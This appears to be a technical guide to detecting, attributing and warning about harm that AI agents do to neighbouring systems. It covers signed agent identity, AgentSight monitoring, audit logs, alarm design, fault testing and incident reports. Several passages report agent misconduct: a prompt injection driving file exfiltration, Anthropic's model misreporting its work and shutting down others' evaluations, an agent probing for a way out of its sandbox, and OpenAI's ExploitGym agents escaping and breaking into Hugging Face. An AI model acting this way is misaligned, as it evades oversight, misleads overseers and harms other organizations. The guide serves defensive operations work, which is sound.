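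According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), OpenTelemetry moved these conventions into their own repository in June 2026, along with those for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to outside tools. As of August 21, they were still marked "Development" and had no official release. A team can use them now, but the labels may change.

### Identifying agents on the open web

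A website can't issue accounts to every agent that might visit. Most sites identify programs by the name each one sends (its user agent) and its network address, and an investigator can sometimes learn a surprising amount from these.

In August 2026, a program named "arwp-scanner/0.1" sent 56 requests to a blog, as hrbrmstr explains in *A Scanner Named ARWP* (2026). An automated daily report counted only 14 requests and labeled the program a likely WordPress scanner, though the site doesn't use WordPress. A web search then led to an open-source scanner that checks whether sites publish information for AI agents, and its code matched the requests. The requests came from eight network addresses, all belonging to GitHub's service for running automated jobs. So hrbrmstr had identified the software and the machines, but not the person who started the scan. GitHub presumably has that information.

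The scanner caused no trouble, and its name was accurate. But a misbehaving program can use another program's name, and an IP address at a large cloud provider may belong to a different customer an hour later.

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that replaces these weak clues with a cryptographic signature. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, formed a working group for it in October 2025 (IESG, *WG Action*, 2025). *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the current version. An agent's provider keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. The agent signs each request and includes that web address. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature, and can then limit or block requests that include that web address, just as it would limit or block requests from a network address.

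A valid signature proves that somebody with a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major say it doesn't prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anybody authorized the request. Their draft doesn't cover delegation from one agent to another. They also warn against inferring anything from a missing signature, since most requests don't have one.

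The draft, dated September 1, 2026, isn't yet a standard, and companies have only started to use it. Meta's Muse agent began signing requests around October 12, but by the end of the month it was still signing few of them, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026).

Even if every agent signed every request, a website could still identify only the service that runs the agent. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) identifies this as a central problem with agents that act for millions of people. Suppose an assistant sends a shop 1,000 requests a second on behalf of 10,000 customers, and 900 of those requests come from one customer's instruction to copy the whole catalog. If the shop can identify only the assistant, it can't slow down that customer's requests without slowing down everyone else's.

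One answer is a hashed user ID, a code that stands for an account without revealing whose it is. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that this ID lets a site act on one account behind a shared agent. The shop could then limit the customer who is copying the catalog without affecting the other 9,999.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let sites limit how much a bot requests without tying any request to a particular sender. This could prevent an overload while protecting privacy, but the site would have less evidence for tracing any damage that still occurred. That trade-off may be reasonable for a host that only needs to control load, but probably not for one that lets agents change customer records.

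### AgentSight and the agent's own machine

Unlike the website, the agent operator knows who gave the instruction, but it may not know everything the agent did, because one command can start a script that starts several other programs.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, connect the two by watching the machine on which an agent runs. Their tool uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. It records the messages between the agent and its model, and separately records the programs, files and network connections that the agent opens. It then matches them in three ways:

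- It keeps a family tree of processes, so that a program started by a script started by the agent still counts as the agent's.
- It looks for actions that closely follow a model's response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- It looks for text that appears in both records, such as a file name in the model's response and in a later command.

A second model reads the combined record and explains anything that looks wrong.

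Zheng and colleagues describe three cases. In the first, a test web page contained hidden instructions that made a coding agent send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37 and connected the page to the transfer. In the second, a research agent kept calling a search tool with the same incorrect arguments and getting the same error. In the third, six coding agents worked on one project, and some did minor harm to their neighbors by locking files the others needed, which forced them to wait and retry.

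| Task | Time without AgentSight | Time with AgentSight | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code project | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a project | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average increase is 2.9%, which most operators could accept. But Zheng and colleagues ran each test only three times, and model response times vary, so the differences between tasks may not mean much. The cases show that the tool can find these problems, but the paper doesn't report how often the tool misses links or makes mistaken ones, and two unrelated actions can easily occur within half a second on a busy machine.

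For the record-cleaning agent, AgentSight could link the model's decision to start more workers to the connections those workers opened. It couldn't detect that billing was waiting, because that happened on the host's machine. The operator would need to match its own record with the host's, using a trace identifier or at least accurate clocks. The operator would also have to protect its record, which contains everything the agent exchanged with its model, including customers' details.

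### What the records need to contain

Nian and colleagues propose five requirements for establishing, once an agent has acted, what happened, whether it complied with policy and who was responsible.

| Requirement | What it would mean for the record-cleaning agent |
|---|---|
| Action recoverability | The log contains each query and its result |
| Lifecycle coverage | It also shows retries, approvals and the start of each worker |
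| Policy checkability | It has the facts needed to check each rule, such as how many connections the run held |
| Responsibility attribution | It links each worker to the agent, the instruction and the person who gave it |
| Evidence integrity | Nobody can change the log later without leaving a sign |

A rule can be impossible to check if the log lacks one necessary fact, however long the log is. Suppose the company allows each run ten connections. If the log contains every query but not the number of connections, we can't tell from it whether the agent broke the rule. Nian and colleagues call such cases undecidable.

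Keeping these records needn't be slow. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, a program that checks each of an agent's tool calls before it runs and writes a signed record. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay wouldn't be noticeable.

Aegis records which agent made a call and in which session, but not the whole chain of agents and people behind it. Web Bot Auth has the same gap. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence comes from tools they built themselves and that they haven't yet fully audited a deployed system.

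### Where the chain breaks

A shared key doesn't identify which agent or service used it, so the trace fails at its first step. If billing and the record-cleaning agent share a database account, the host may still be able to separate their 85 connections by network address, unless both run on the same machine. Revoking the key would stop billing as well as the agent. Meunier and Major warn against sharing a signing key among unrelated agents for similar reasons.

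Sub-agents make it harder to trace an action to the instruction that caused it. The log might show that worker 12 sent a slow query without showing which agent started worker 12. An investigator could then blame a fault in that worker, when the real mistake was starting 15 of them. Each agent can fix this by passing its run number to any agent it starts, but this works only if all of them use software that keeps the number.

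When an agent uses a third-party tool, another organization may hold the record of what happened. Suppose the agent uses an outside company's tool to check addresses, and the tool looks them up in a national postal database. The database records the tool company's key, and the tool company records its customer's key. Only the customer can link the request to run 4817. If the tool drops the trace identifier, the three organizations have to compare times and request counts, if they are willing to cooperate. Nian and colleagues list combining such partial records as an open problem.

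The host's records may be missing too. PgBouncer can show which clients are waiting now, but if nobody saved that list at 10:07, an engineer who looks at noon will find a healthy pool. The agent operator could then prove that its agent opened 45 connections, but not that billing had to wait because of them.

Investigators can sometimes recover part of a lost chain linking damage to an agent. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes, so that someone with the key can later work out which agent wrote what. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned 82–87% of tokens to the correct agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, however, its success rate at identifying agents was only 22–24%. The method might help trace a misleading report that several agents wrote together, but not a surplus database connection, which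 has no text to analyze.

### When every agent behaves normally

All of these methods assume that an individual culprit can be found. Zhang and colleagues warn that CPI² works less well when several programs cause a slowdown together but have little effect individually.

Suppose three teams each run an agent on the shared database. Agent A normally uses 20 connections, B uses 15 and C uses 10, but they usually run at different times. One morning all three run at once, while billing and the other services need 65 connections. Total demand is 110, so ten requests have to wait. Each agent is using no more than usual, so comparing it with its own history doesn't reveal the problem.

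There are at least three ways to divide up the ten waiting requests:

| Agent | Connections | Start time | Average share | Marginal contribution | By order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 9:00 | 3.3 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 15 | 9:30 | 3.3 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 10:00 | 3.3 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 45 | | 10 | 30 | 10 |

The average share splits the harm equally, which is easy to explain but gives A and C the same share even though A uses twice as many connections. Dividing the harm in proportion to use would give A 4.4, B 3.3 and C 2.2.

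An agent's marginal contribution is the amount of harm that would have been avoided if only that agent hadn't run. If any one of the three agents hadn't run, demand would have been at most 100 and nobody would have waited, so each agent's marginal contribution is all ten. Together, the contributions add up to three times the actual harm. They can also add up to zero, as with the two agents that would each have filled the same disk alone.

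Assigning blame by order of arrival puts all of it on C, the smallest of the three agents, because the pool was full but nothing was waiting until C started. If they had started in the opposite order, A would have taken all the blame for the same overload. Averaging the blame over all six possible orders removes the effect of timing and gives each agent 3.3 again. Economists call this average the Shapley value.

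Which measure to use depends on the decision. To end the overload now, the host can use marginal contribution, which shows that pausing any one agent would be enough, and pause the least urgent one. Proportional use is probably the fairest way to divide the cost of a larger pool. Order of arrival suggests that having each agent check for free connections before it starts could prevent a repeat.

Any of these numbers can also distract from the host's part in the problem. The database team let three agents share a pool without limiting any of them or scheduling them at separate times. If all three teams followed the rules they were given, the rules should be fixed first.

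### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several large American services failed within about a week. Some customers of the bank JPMorgan Chase couldn't use their accounts, Microsoft's Outlook users lost access to email, and United Airlines briefly delayed departures. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered the longest nationwide halt to departing flights since September 11, 2001.

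Many people online quickly blamed AI agents, Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing. The organizations themselves gave other explanations:

| Organization | Stated cause |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug that delayed transactions with other banks |
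| United Airlines | A technology problem |
| FAA | A flood of network traffic that destabilized old equipment |
| Microsoft | A months-old bug, increased traffic and reduced server capacity |

None of these explanations mentions an agent, but an agent could still have been involved. The explanations are short, United's is consistent with almost any cause, and the organizations that gave them had a reason to limit embarrassment.

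Experts disagreed about whether AI played any role. Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the monitoring company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages were a decades-old kind of cascading failure and had nothing to do with AI-written code. Others said AI had contributed indirectly. AI models had become very good at finding security flaws, so institutions were rushing to update their software, and hurried updates cause outages. Mathis (2026) reports in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* that experts cited by The Washington Sun attributed most of the failures to attempts to fix flaws found by AI. But Walker's summary of the four stated causes doesn't mention any such fix.

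The claim that "AI caused the outages" can mean that an agent overloaded a system, that AI-written code contained a bug, or that people broke something while repairing flaws that AI had found. An investigator would check each client's traffic records for the first, and the history of software changes for the other two. The remedies also differ, since limiting agents' access to a bank's systems would not prevent outages caused by a rushed security update.

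The outages may not even have had a common cause. Downdetector, which collects users' reports of problems, received nearly 6 million from the United States in the seven days ending November 16, the most in any week for a year. That week's cluster of failures looked like a trend, but Walker also reports only three major outages in the past 30 days, compared with a typical five.

Microsoft and the FAA both partly blamed heavy traffic. Agents may have sent some of it, and so may people who kept reloading their email. Separating the two would require a breakdown of the traffic by client, which neither explanation includes in Walker's account.

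## Setting alarm thresholds and testing the detectors

People have to notice damage before they can trace it to an agent, and on a busy system they usually need an automatic alarm to notice it. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* evaluates alarms by four properties. Precision is the share of alarms that correspond to significant events, and recall is the share of significant events that trigger an alarm. Detection time is how long the alarm takes to go off after a problem starts, and reset time is how long it continues after the problem ends.

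Improving one of these usually makes another worse. Suppose an alarm goes off as soon as any client has to wait for a database connection. On the day of the backlog, it goes off at 10:05:30. The host could avoid alarms about brief, harmless queues by having the alarm go off only after clients have been waiting for five minutes. It would then go off at 10:10:30, and an agent that caused a four-minute queue every ten minutes would never trigger it. In an extreme example from Google, a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten, but its alarm requires ten minutes of continuous errors. The alarm never goes off, although each failure uses almost 12% of the errors the service is allowed in a month.

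### Why most alarms about rare harm are false

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 runs a day, and 10 of those runs harm a neighboring system. A detector catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,890 | 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 109 alarms, about 8%, are real. The detector flags only 1% of harmless runs, but there are 999 harmless runs for every harmful one. If an engineer needs ten minutes to check each alarm, finding those nine problems takes 18 hours of work a day, and the engineers will probably start ignoring the alarms. With 100 harmful runs a day instead of 10, almost half of the alarms from the same detector would be real.

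The company could raise an alarm only when two signals of this quality agree. If their errors are independent, both will flag about 8 of the 10 harmful runs each day (10 × 0.9 × 0.9) and about 1 of the 9,990 harmless ones (9,990 × 0.01 × 0.01). Almost 90% of alarms would then be real, but the company would miss about one more harmful run a day than with one signal.

Two real signals are rarely independent, because the same cause can trigger false alarms in both. The number of waiting clients and billing's p99 latency both rise at the end of the month, with or without an agent. If the second signal also raises 20 of the first one's 100 false alarms, only 8 of the 28 alarms they share are real, or 29%. Both signals can also miss the same harm, since neither reacts to a wrongly merged customer. Billing's p99 and the agent's own connection count make a better pair, because a busy month-end raises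 only the first.

Chen and colleagues' study of Microsoft's cloud incidents found false-alarm rates of 11.0% for generative AI services and 3.8% for other services. These appear to be shares of recorded incidents, so about nine in ten were real. Monitors can keep false alarms this low by waiting for strong evidence. One monitor in the study raises a serious incident only if more than 4% of a service's calls fail over 60 minutes. The record-cleaning agent delays 2% of billing's requests, so this monitor would not raise a serious incident even if it counted the delays as failures.

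### Alarms based on an error budget

An error budget is the amount of failure that a service-level objective allows. If 99.9% of requests must succeed over 30 days, the budget is the other 0.1%. The burn rate measures how fast a service is using it up:

burn rate = share of requests that fail ÷ share allowed to fail

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days. At 10, it lasts three. Google suggests these starting points for alarms:

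| Budget used | Period | Burn rate | Recent period also checked | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | 5 minutes | Alert an engineer now |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | 30 minutes | Alert an engineer now |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | 6 hours | Open a ticket for a working day |

The alarm goes off only if the burn rate is too high over both periods. The longer period prevents alarms for brief spikes, and the shorter one makes the alarm stop soon after the problem does. A single rule would miss some serious problems. In Google's example, an alarm set at a burn rate of 36 never goes off at a rate of 35, although that rate would use up the whole month's budget in 20.5 hours.

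Suppose billing's objective is for 99.9% of requests to finish within a second. On the day of the backlog, 2% take longer, so the burn rate is 20. The one-hour average passes the limit after about 43 minutes, and the alarm goes off at about 10:50. If the objective is 99%, the burn rate is only 2. An eight-hour backlog then uses about 2% of the month's budget and raises no alarm. The same backlog every day would use two thirds of the budget and still raise no alarm. That may be acceptable, but the billing team should know this when choosing the objective.

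Burn rates work poorly for neighboring services that receive few requests. If a service with a 99.9% objective receives ten requests an hour, one failure gives it a burn rate of 100 for that hour and uses 13.9% of its monthly error budget. Google suggests combining small services or adding artificial requests, but warns that either can hide a real failure.

Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), a draft specification, applies error budgets to AI agents. Its built-in measurements include the agent's task success, response time and cost, but none covers a neighboring service, so a company would have to add billing's latency itself. The draft's burn-rate formula also looks wrong, because it divides the allowed share of errors by the number of seconds in the period. Taken literally, this gives a service that is exactly on budget a burn rate of at least 3,600 instead of 1, while the draft's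 critical alarm goes off at 10. A test with made-up data and a known answer would reveal this within minutes.

### Limits for damage that builds up slowly

For damage that builds up gradually, Google Cloud recommends a longer period and a threshold only slightly above the acceptable level. This works for a low, steady rate of errors, but some slow damage produces no errors until a resource runs out.

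If an agent leaves ten more scripts running each day, and each day's ten together add one query a second, the load on a database that normally handles 100 queries a second will double in 100 days. An alarm that compares each day with the average of the previous seven and goes off at a 20% increase would never go off, because the average rises too and each day's load is at most 4% above it.

A limit on cumulative change avoids this by counting from a fixed point. The host could allow the agent 20 running scripts, however old they are, and the agent would reach that limit in two days. A limit can also restrict how many mistakes build up when no detector recognizes them. If the agent must stop after every 20,000 merges until a person has reviewed a sample, and 0.5% of merges are wrong, about 100 mistakes can accumulate between reviews.

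AWS's *Accelerating agentic AI innovation with Unified Operations* recommends hard stops on an agent's tool calls, spending and session length. These would end a runaway session, but the limits reset with each new session, so an agent that runs every night could still do damage that builds up slowly. To limit that damage, the host has to count what remains in the shared system after each session ends.

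### When to pause an agent automatically

An automatic pause is faster than a call to an engineer, but false alarms trigger it too. With the single detector above, the company would make about 11 needless pauses for every useful one, so automatic pausing is worthwhile only if a useful pause saves more than 11 times what a needless one costs. With two independent signals, it is worthwhile if a useful pause saves as little as an eighth of what a needless one costs.

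Pausing the record-cleaning agent needlessly does little harm, because a customer record can usually wait an hour. Even the detector that is right 8% of the time might therefore justify a pause. Using the same detector to pause an agent that approves payments would do more harm than good.

The host can also limit the agent before pausing it. It could stop the agent from adding workers when the pool is 90% full, cut it to three workers when clients start to wait, and pause it fully only when billing misses its objective. But the host should stop the agent at once if it takes an action that nobody can undo, such as deleting far more records than the task requires.

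Existing rules for stopping agents mostly respond to failures the agent itself encounters. AWS's *Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* gives the example of cutting off calls to a service after 50% errors in 60 seconds or five timeouts in a row, then trying again every 30 seconds. This protects a struggling service from retries. Microsoft's draft isolates an agent when its failure count reaches five, but each success lowers the count by one, so at 99% task success the record-cleaning agent would almost never reach five. Neither rule would detect a problem in billing. Microsoft (2026) also describes an emergency switch for stopping agents, but somebody still has to decide when to use it.

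### When the pause does the damage

In October 2025, an automatic safety measure worsened part of a major AWS outage that involved no AI agent. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that new servers were going into service before their network settings had arrived. Health checks on them alternately failed and passed, even though the equipment was often healthy. Each failed check took equipment out of service until a later check passed.

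The extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered a larger automatic response that took still more capacity away from some customers. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off the automatic response, which returned the healthy equipment to service and ended the connection errors. AWS then limited how much capacity one load balancer can remove in this way.

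Hosts could set a similar limit on automatic pauses, for example by requiring a person's approval to pause more than three agents in an hour. Microsoft's draft requires detection software to block or isolate agents when the software has an internal error. This is sensible for an agent that can delete a database, but a crash in one detector could then stop every agent it monitors.

How a host pauses an agent also affects other systems. If it freezes the record-cleaning agent mid-transaction, the locked rows stay locked, and billing might have to wait until somebody resumes the agent. Ending the agent's database session instead would release the locks and cancel the unfinished transaction, but it would not reverse merges the agent had already saved. AWS recommends compensating transactions, which reverse completed steps, but splitting a merged customer record could overwrite changes billing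 has made since. Reversing 4,000 merges at once could also fill the connection pool again. Because work piles up during a pause, the agent should restart with only a few workers.

### Planting a fault on purpose

A host can find out whether its alarms work by causing a small, reversible version of the harm. In the running example, the test might go like this:

1. The host chooses a harm, such as a shortage of database connections, and writes down which alarm should go off and how soon.
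2. It bounds the harm. A test program will hold 35 connections for at most ten minutes, which raises normal demand from 75 to 110. A separate timer will close the connections if the program crashes, and the test will end early if billing's p99 latency passes two seconds.
3. It plants the fault without warning the engineers on duty. One person on each team knows about the test and can stop it.
4. It records whether anyone noticed, when, and who it was. The pool alarm might go off within seconds while billing's engineers spend the ten minutes searching their own code.
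5. It removes the fault and checks that everything has returned to normal.

Other kinds of damage need different tests:

| Harm | Bounded version | How to undo it | What should catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held lock | Lock an invented customer's row for two minutes while a test invoice waits for it | End the transaction | The list of blocked sessions |
| Filling disk | Write 20 GB an hour, up to 100 GB | Delete the file | The alarm on free space |
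| Wrong merge | Merge two invented customers | Restore the saved originals | A data check or a reviewer |
| Leftover script | Run a small query every ten seconds for a week | Stop the script | A count of running scripts |

AWS's *Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends running fault experiments at least monthly, outside the live system, with written criteria for passing. Testing on a copy is safer, but it can't show whether the real billing team would notice. AWS also recommends quarterly "game days", when the operations team deliberately causes failures in a realistic environment and practices responding to them. By default, Microsoft's draft limits an experiment to 30 minutes but applies it to all of the target's traffic and sets no conditions for stopping early.

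The host should log each planted fault separately from the detector's own records, as the injection software in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) does. Otherwise, a fault that the detector missed might not appear in any record. A detector tested mostly on crashes will look better than it is. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a study of faults in cloud software, cautions that crashes at start-up are easier to detect than data corruption that appears later.

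### An observer tested by sabotage

In Wu's earlier study, people found roughly 70% of the silent failures by reading the assistant's output. Wu tried to automate part of that work on the same assistant in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), using a program called an observer. It looks for false but believable output, like the report of a platform crisis that never happened.

The observer reads the assistant's output once a day. Five fixed rules search for signs of past failures, such as error codes in text meant for the user or a filler sentence repeated three times. If a rule fires, a language model judges the text. The model has to quote its evidence exactly, and the software discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the text.

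Wu first tested the rules alone, without the model:

| Test cases | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Known failures | 6 | 6 |
| Legitimate output | 4 | 0 |
| New kinds of false output | 4 | 0 |

Wu then switched off the observer's rule for catching each known failure. All six failures went undetected, which confirms that each rule had been catching its failure. This was a reasonable precaution, because Wu had once found 67 checks in the same system that had been running empty commands for months.

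These samples are small. A detector that catches only 61% of such failures would have a 5% chance of catching all six in a random sample, and the six known failures weren't random, since Wu designed the rules around past failures. A detector that wrongly flags half of all legitimate output would have a 6% chance of flagging none of the four clean cases. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, a team would need about 300 harmless cases without a false alarm.

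Wu also pre-registered the live trial, fixing the rules for judging it before anyone looked at the data. For 26 days, the observer recorded its verdicts without alerting anyone. It flagged nothing, although in a run just before this period it had mistaken repeated star ratings for filler, an error Wu fixed the same day. The observer then ran for 12 recorded days with the power to lower quality scores and raise alerts, and again flagged nothing. With no alarms, its precision was zero divided by zero, so Wu reported it as undefined rather than claiming that there were no false alarms.

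The silence could mean that there was nothing to catch or that the observer couldn't catch what was there. Planting a few false reports in the live system would have helped to show which was true. It might also have exposed one of the observer's ten silent failures, in which the software calculated the quality score before adding the observer's verdicts, so the verdicts had no effect. In another, the observer read only the beginning of a text and reported that the text was cut off. The observer's normal operation didn't fully reveal any of the ten.

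Wu later found an alert that searched the logs for a message the monitored program had never written. The alert had passed its test because the test supplied the same invented message. Testing with a planted fault avoids this mistake if the fault makes the real program fail.

The observer reads only what the assistant sends its own user, so it could not have caught 16 of 24 past incidents, which produced no text for the user. It would also not detect a slow billing service. The study covers one system, and Wu and Claude built the observer, labeled the incidents and reported the results.

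### Testing whether others survive the agent

AWS's 2026 guidance for agents contains 150 recommended practices (*Appendix A*). Its fault tests mostly check whether the agent can cope when something else breaks. AWS's *Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* recommends making tools time out, dropping messages between agents and changing the format of incoming data. The agent should then recover, keep working at a reduced level or ask a person for help. The page also says that agents shouldn't silently corrupt data, a requirement that would protect neighboring systems too.

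One group of practices covers adding agents to existing systems without making established processes less reliable. But the fault test it recommends checks only the agent's own fallback, loss of capability and recovery time. An agent could pass by switching to a backup database, even if that slowed down everyone else using it.

AWS's *Implement tenant-aware performance isolation and throttling* is a clear exception. It recommends regular "noisy neighbor" tests, in which one customer of a shared agent service creates a heavy load and the host checks whether the others still get the service they were promised. This is the right kind of test for external harm, but it covers only customers of the same service.

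A team could use an ordinary fault test to also measure whether an agent harms neighboring systems. For example, the team could make the record-cleaning agent's address checker time out for five minutes. AWS's test would check whether the agent finishes its work. The team could also count the agent's retries and database connections and monitor billing's p99 latency. If the agent finishes by starting 20 more workers, it passes AWS's test but probably fails the test for harm to its neighbors.

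### What Anthropic's 24-hour test missed

Before giving its staff general access to Claude Mythos Preview for agent work, Anthropic had a small group test it for 24 hours. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They looked for attempts to evade safeguards, replayed a week of real requests from internal coding work, and tried to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model). They found no sign of a coherent harmful goal and recommended going ahead, though they did find that the model sometimes claimed to have completed steps it hadn't or misrepresented its work.

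The test missed the most concerning behavior, which Anthropic discovered only through monitored internal use. Staff eventually saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all of them with early versions of the model. In one, the model shut down other users' evaluations.

Anthropic gives three reasons. The automated tester struggled to imitate very long sessions, and many of the worst behaviors were too rare to appear without many sessions. Only a small group had access, so the model was used for fewer kinds of work than it later would be. The 24-hour limit encouraged testers to concentrate on the most obvious failures.

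Anthropic's later monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. Even at a rate of 0.01%, a test of 1,000 responses would have only about a 10% chance of including an attempt, and a 95% chance would require about 30,000 responses. A longer test would help only if it also included the conditions in which these attempts occur. They were most common when the model lacked the access it needed or when an outage blocked its work, and a tester can create both conditions.

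Anthropic still considers the test worthwhile and plans to repeat it, with rehearsals on earlier versions and more checks inside the tools that staff use. Monitored use covers more situations than any test, but the agent is already acting on real systems. Monitoring detected the evaluation shutdown only after other people had lost their work. Limits on what an agent can stop or delete therefore need to be in place from the first day of use, before anyone knows which behaviors the test missed.

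## Getting warnings from the harmed party to the agent operator

Anthropic could investigate the evaluation shutdown on its own because it ran both the agent and the systems the agent disrupted. Suppose instead that the record-cleaning agent belongs to one company and billing to another, and both rent space on a third company's database service. The company that runs billing still has the evidence of harm, and the agent operator still has the evidence of its cause, but the two companies may never have heard of each other.

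The database company can see both accounts, so it is the obvious go-between. It probably can't tell the billing company which customer is causing the trouble, since that would reveal one customer's business to another, but it can warn the agent operator. Its warnings can range from automatic replies that take milliseconds to official reports that take weeks.

### Automatic replies

A server that sends a 429 can include the waiting time in a Retry-After header. The IETF has also been drafting headers that would let a server warn clients before they reach the limit. One gives the policy, such as 600 requests per 60 seconds, and another gives the number of requests left and the time until the count resets.

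Suppose the address-checking service sends the agent's workers a warning that 30 requests remain for the next 20 seconds. At its usual 40 requests a minute, each worker sends about 13 in that time, so none of them slows down. But the 15 workers share the allowance and together send 200 requests, so the service refuses at least 170. The harness would have to add up the workers' requests for the warning to be useful.

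Replies such as HTTP 429 (Too Many Requests) go to the agent's software, and often no person reads them. A 429 also contains no information about the neighbor being harmed.

An agent may also treat a refusal as an obstacle to get around. In May 2026, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent without internet access a task that depended on online files. The agent spent a long time looking for a way around the restriction and tried to break out through an internal service. If it had told a person that the files were unavailable, that person would have seen at once that the task was faulty.

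An operator can set the harness to alert a person when, for example, a service refuses more than 1% of a run's requests. The operator can also give agents an easy way to report that a task seems impossible or that another agent is doing something wrong. An agent that declines to join in without reporting it prevents its own share of the harm, but the operator may not find out about the harm other agents are doing.

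### Abuse and security contacts

A person at the harmed organization can also write to the agent operator. Network providers commonly publish an address for abuse complaints, and a website can list its security contact in a standard file called security.txt.

The message often goes to the wrong people first. A network address may lead only to a cloud provider, which has to work out which customer was using the address and forward the complaint. The contact on that customer's account may be an accountant. Security.txt is meant for reporting vulnerabilities, so a security team might close a complaint about slow invoices as outside its responsibility.

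A complaint that "your agent is slowing us down" gives the operator nothing to search for. In the running example, the database company could write something like this:

> From 10:07 to 10:40 UTC today, your account held 45 database connections, up from its usual 10. Other customers waited more than a second for a connection. Please reduce your use to 10 connections and tell us when you have done so.

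The operator can identify run 4817 from the time and the number of connections, and the message doesn't name the billing company. If the agent sent its run number when it connected, the database company should include that number too.

### Status pages and public notices

A host that doesn't know whom to contact can publish a notice for everyone, which also lets neighbors stop looking for faults in their own software. But status pages are often updated late. GitHub, for example, took almost four hours to post its first notice about the faulty merges. Status pages also usually describe the host's service, not the client that overloaded it.

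An agent operator that reads such a notice may also consider only whether it might be a victim. If its own agent appears to be working well, the operator has little reason to suspect that agent of causing the problem. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI read a public notice about an attack by its own agents.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym when agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. These agents were attacking, unlike an agent that slows down billing by accident, but the incident is unusually well documented and shows how two organizations can each hold only part of the evidence.

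The following timeline comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | Signal | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal OpenAI team | Agents were exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | In early July, leaders of incident response still didn't know about the message board |
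| June 27 | OpenAI's security responders | An alert about network scanning | Linked it to an ExploitGym test and let the test continue |
| July 4–5 | OpenAI's responders | The agents' heavy use took an internal software-package service offline | Repaired the service and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| By July 13 | Hugging Face | A combination of security alerts | Cut off the intruder's access |
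| July 16 | Hugging Face | Its own investigation | Announced the intrusion without knowing who ran the agents |
| July 17 | OpenAI | Hugging Face's announcement | Asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | OpenAI | An alert about unusual activity involving accounts and permissions | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Both companies | The same stolen credentials appeared in both investigations | Connected the two incidents |

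On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. It also told OpenAI that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation.

The companies had been in contact three days earlier, but OpenAI had asked only about damage to its own data. If OpenAI had also searched its agents' records for Hugging Face's name, it would probably have found the connection then. An agent operator should run this kind of search whenever a service its agents might reach reports an incident. Hugging Face could also have asked OpenAI about the server name if it had found the name by then, but neither company's account shows whether it had.

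OpenAI had missed earlier chances to prevent the attack. The people who received the June 27 alert correctly traced it to a test but saw no need to stop the test. A week later, the same kind of activity caused an outage. A warning therefore has to reach somebody who recognizes its importance and has the authority to stop the agent. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

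Hugging Face had missed signals too. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several of Hugging Face's security tools issued alerts, but nobody combined them or raised their priority in time. Much of the attack happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. A harmed organization without that expertise would have much less evidence to send to anyone.

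### Disagreements about the timeline

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the first contact to July 16, based on a talk by OpenAI, but OpenAI's later report dates it to July 17. Accounts also differ on when OpenAI realized that its agents were responsible. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, two people told Reuters that it was on July 16, after Hugging Face's announcement, while OpenAI says it was on July 20.

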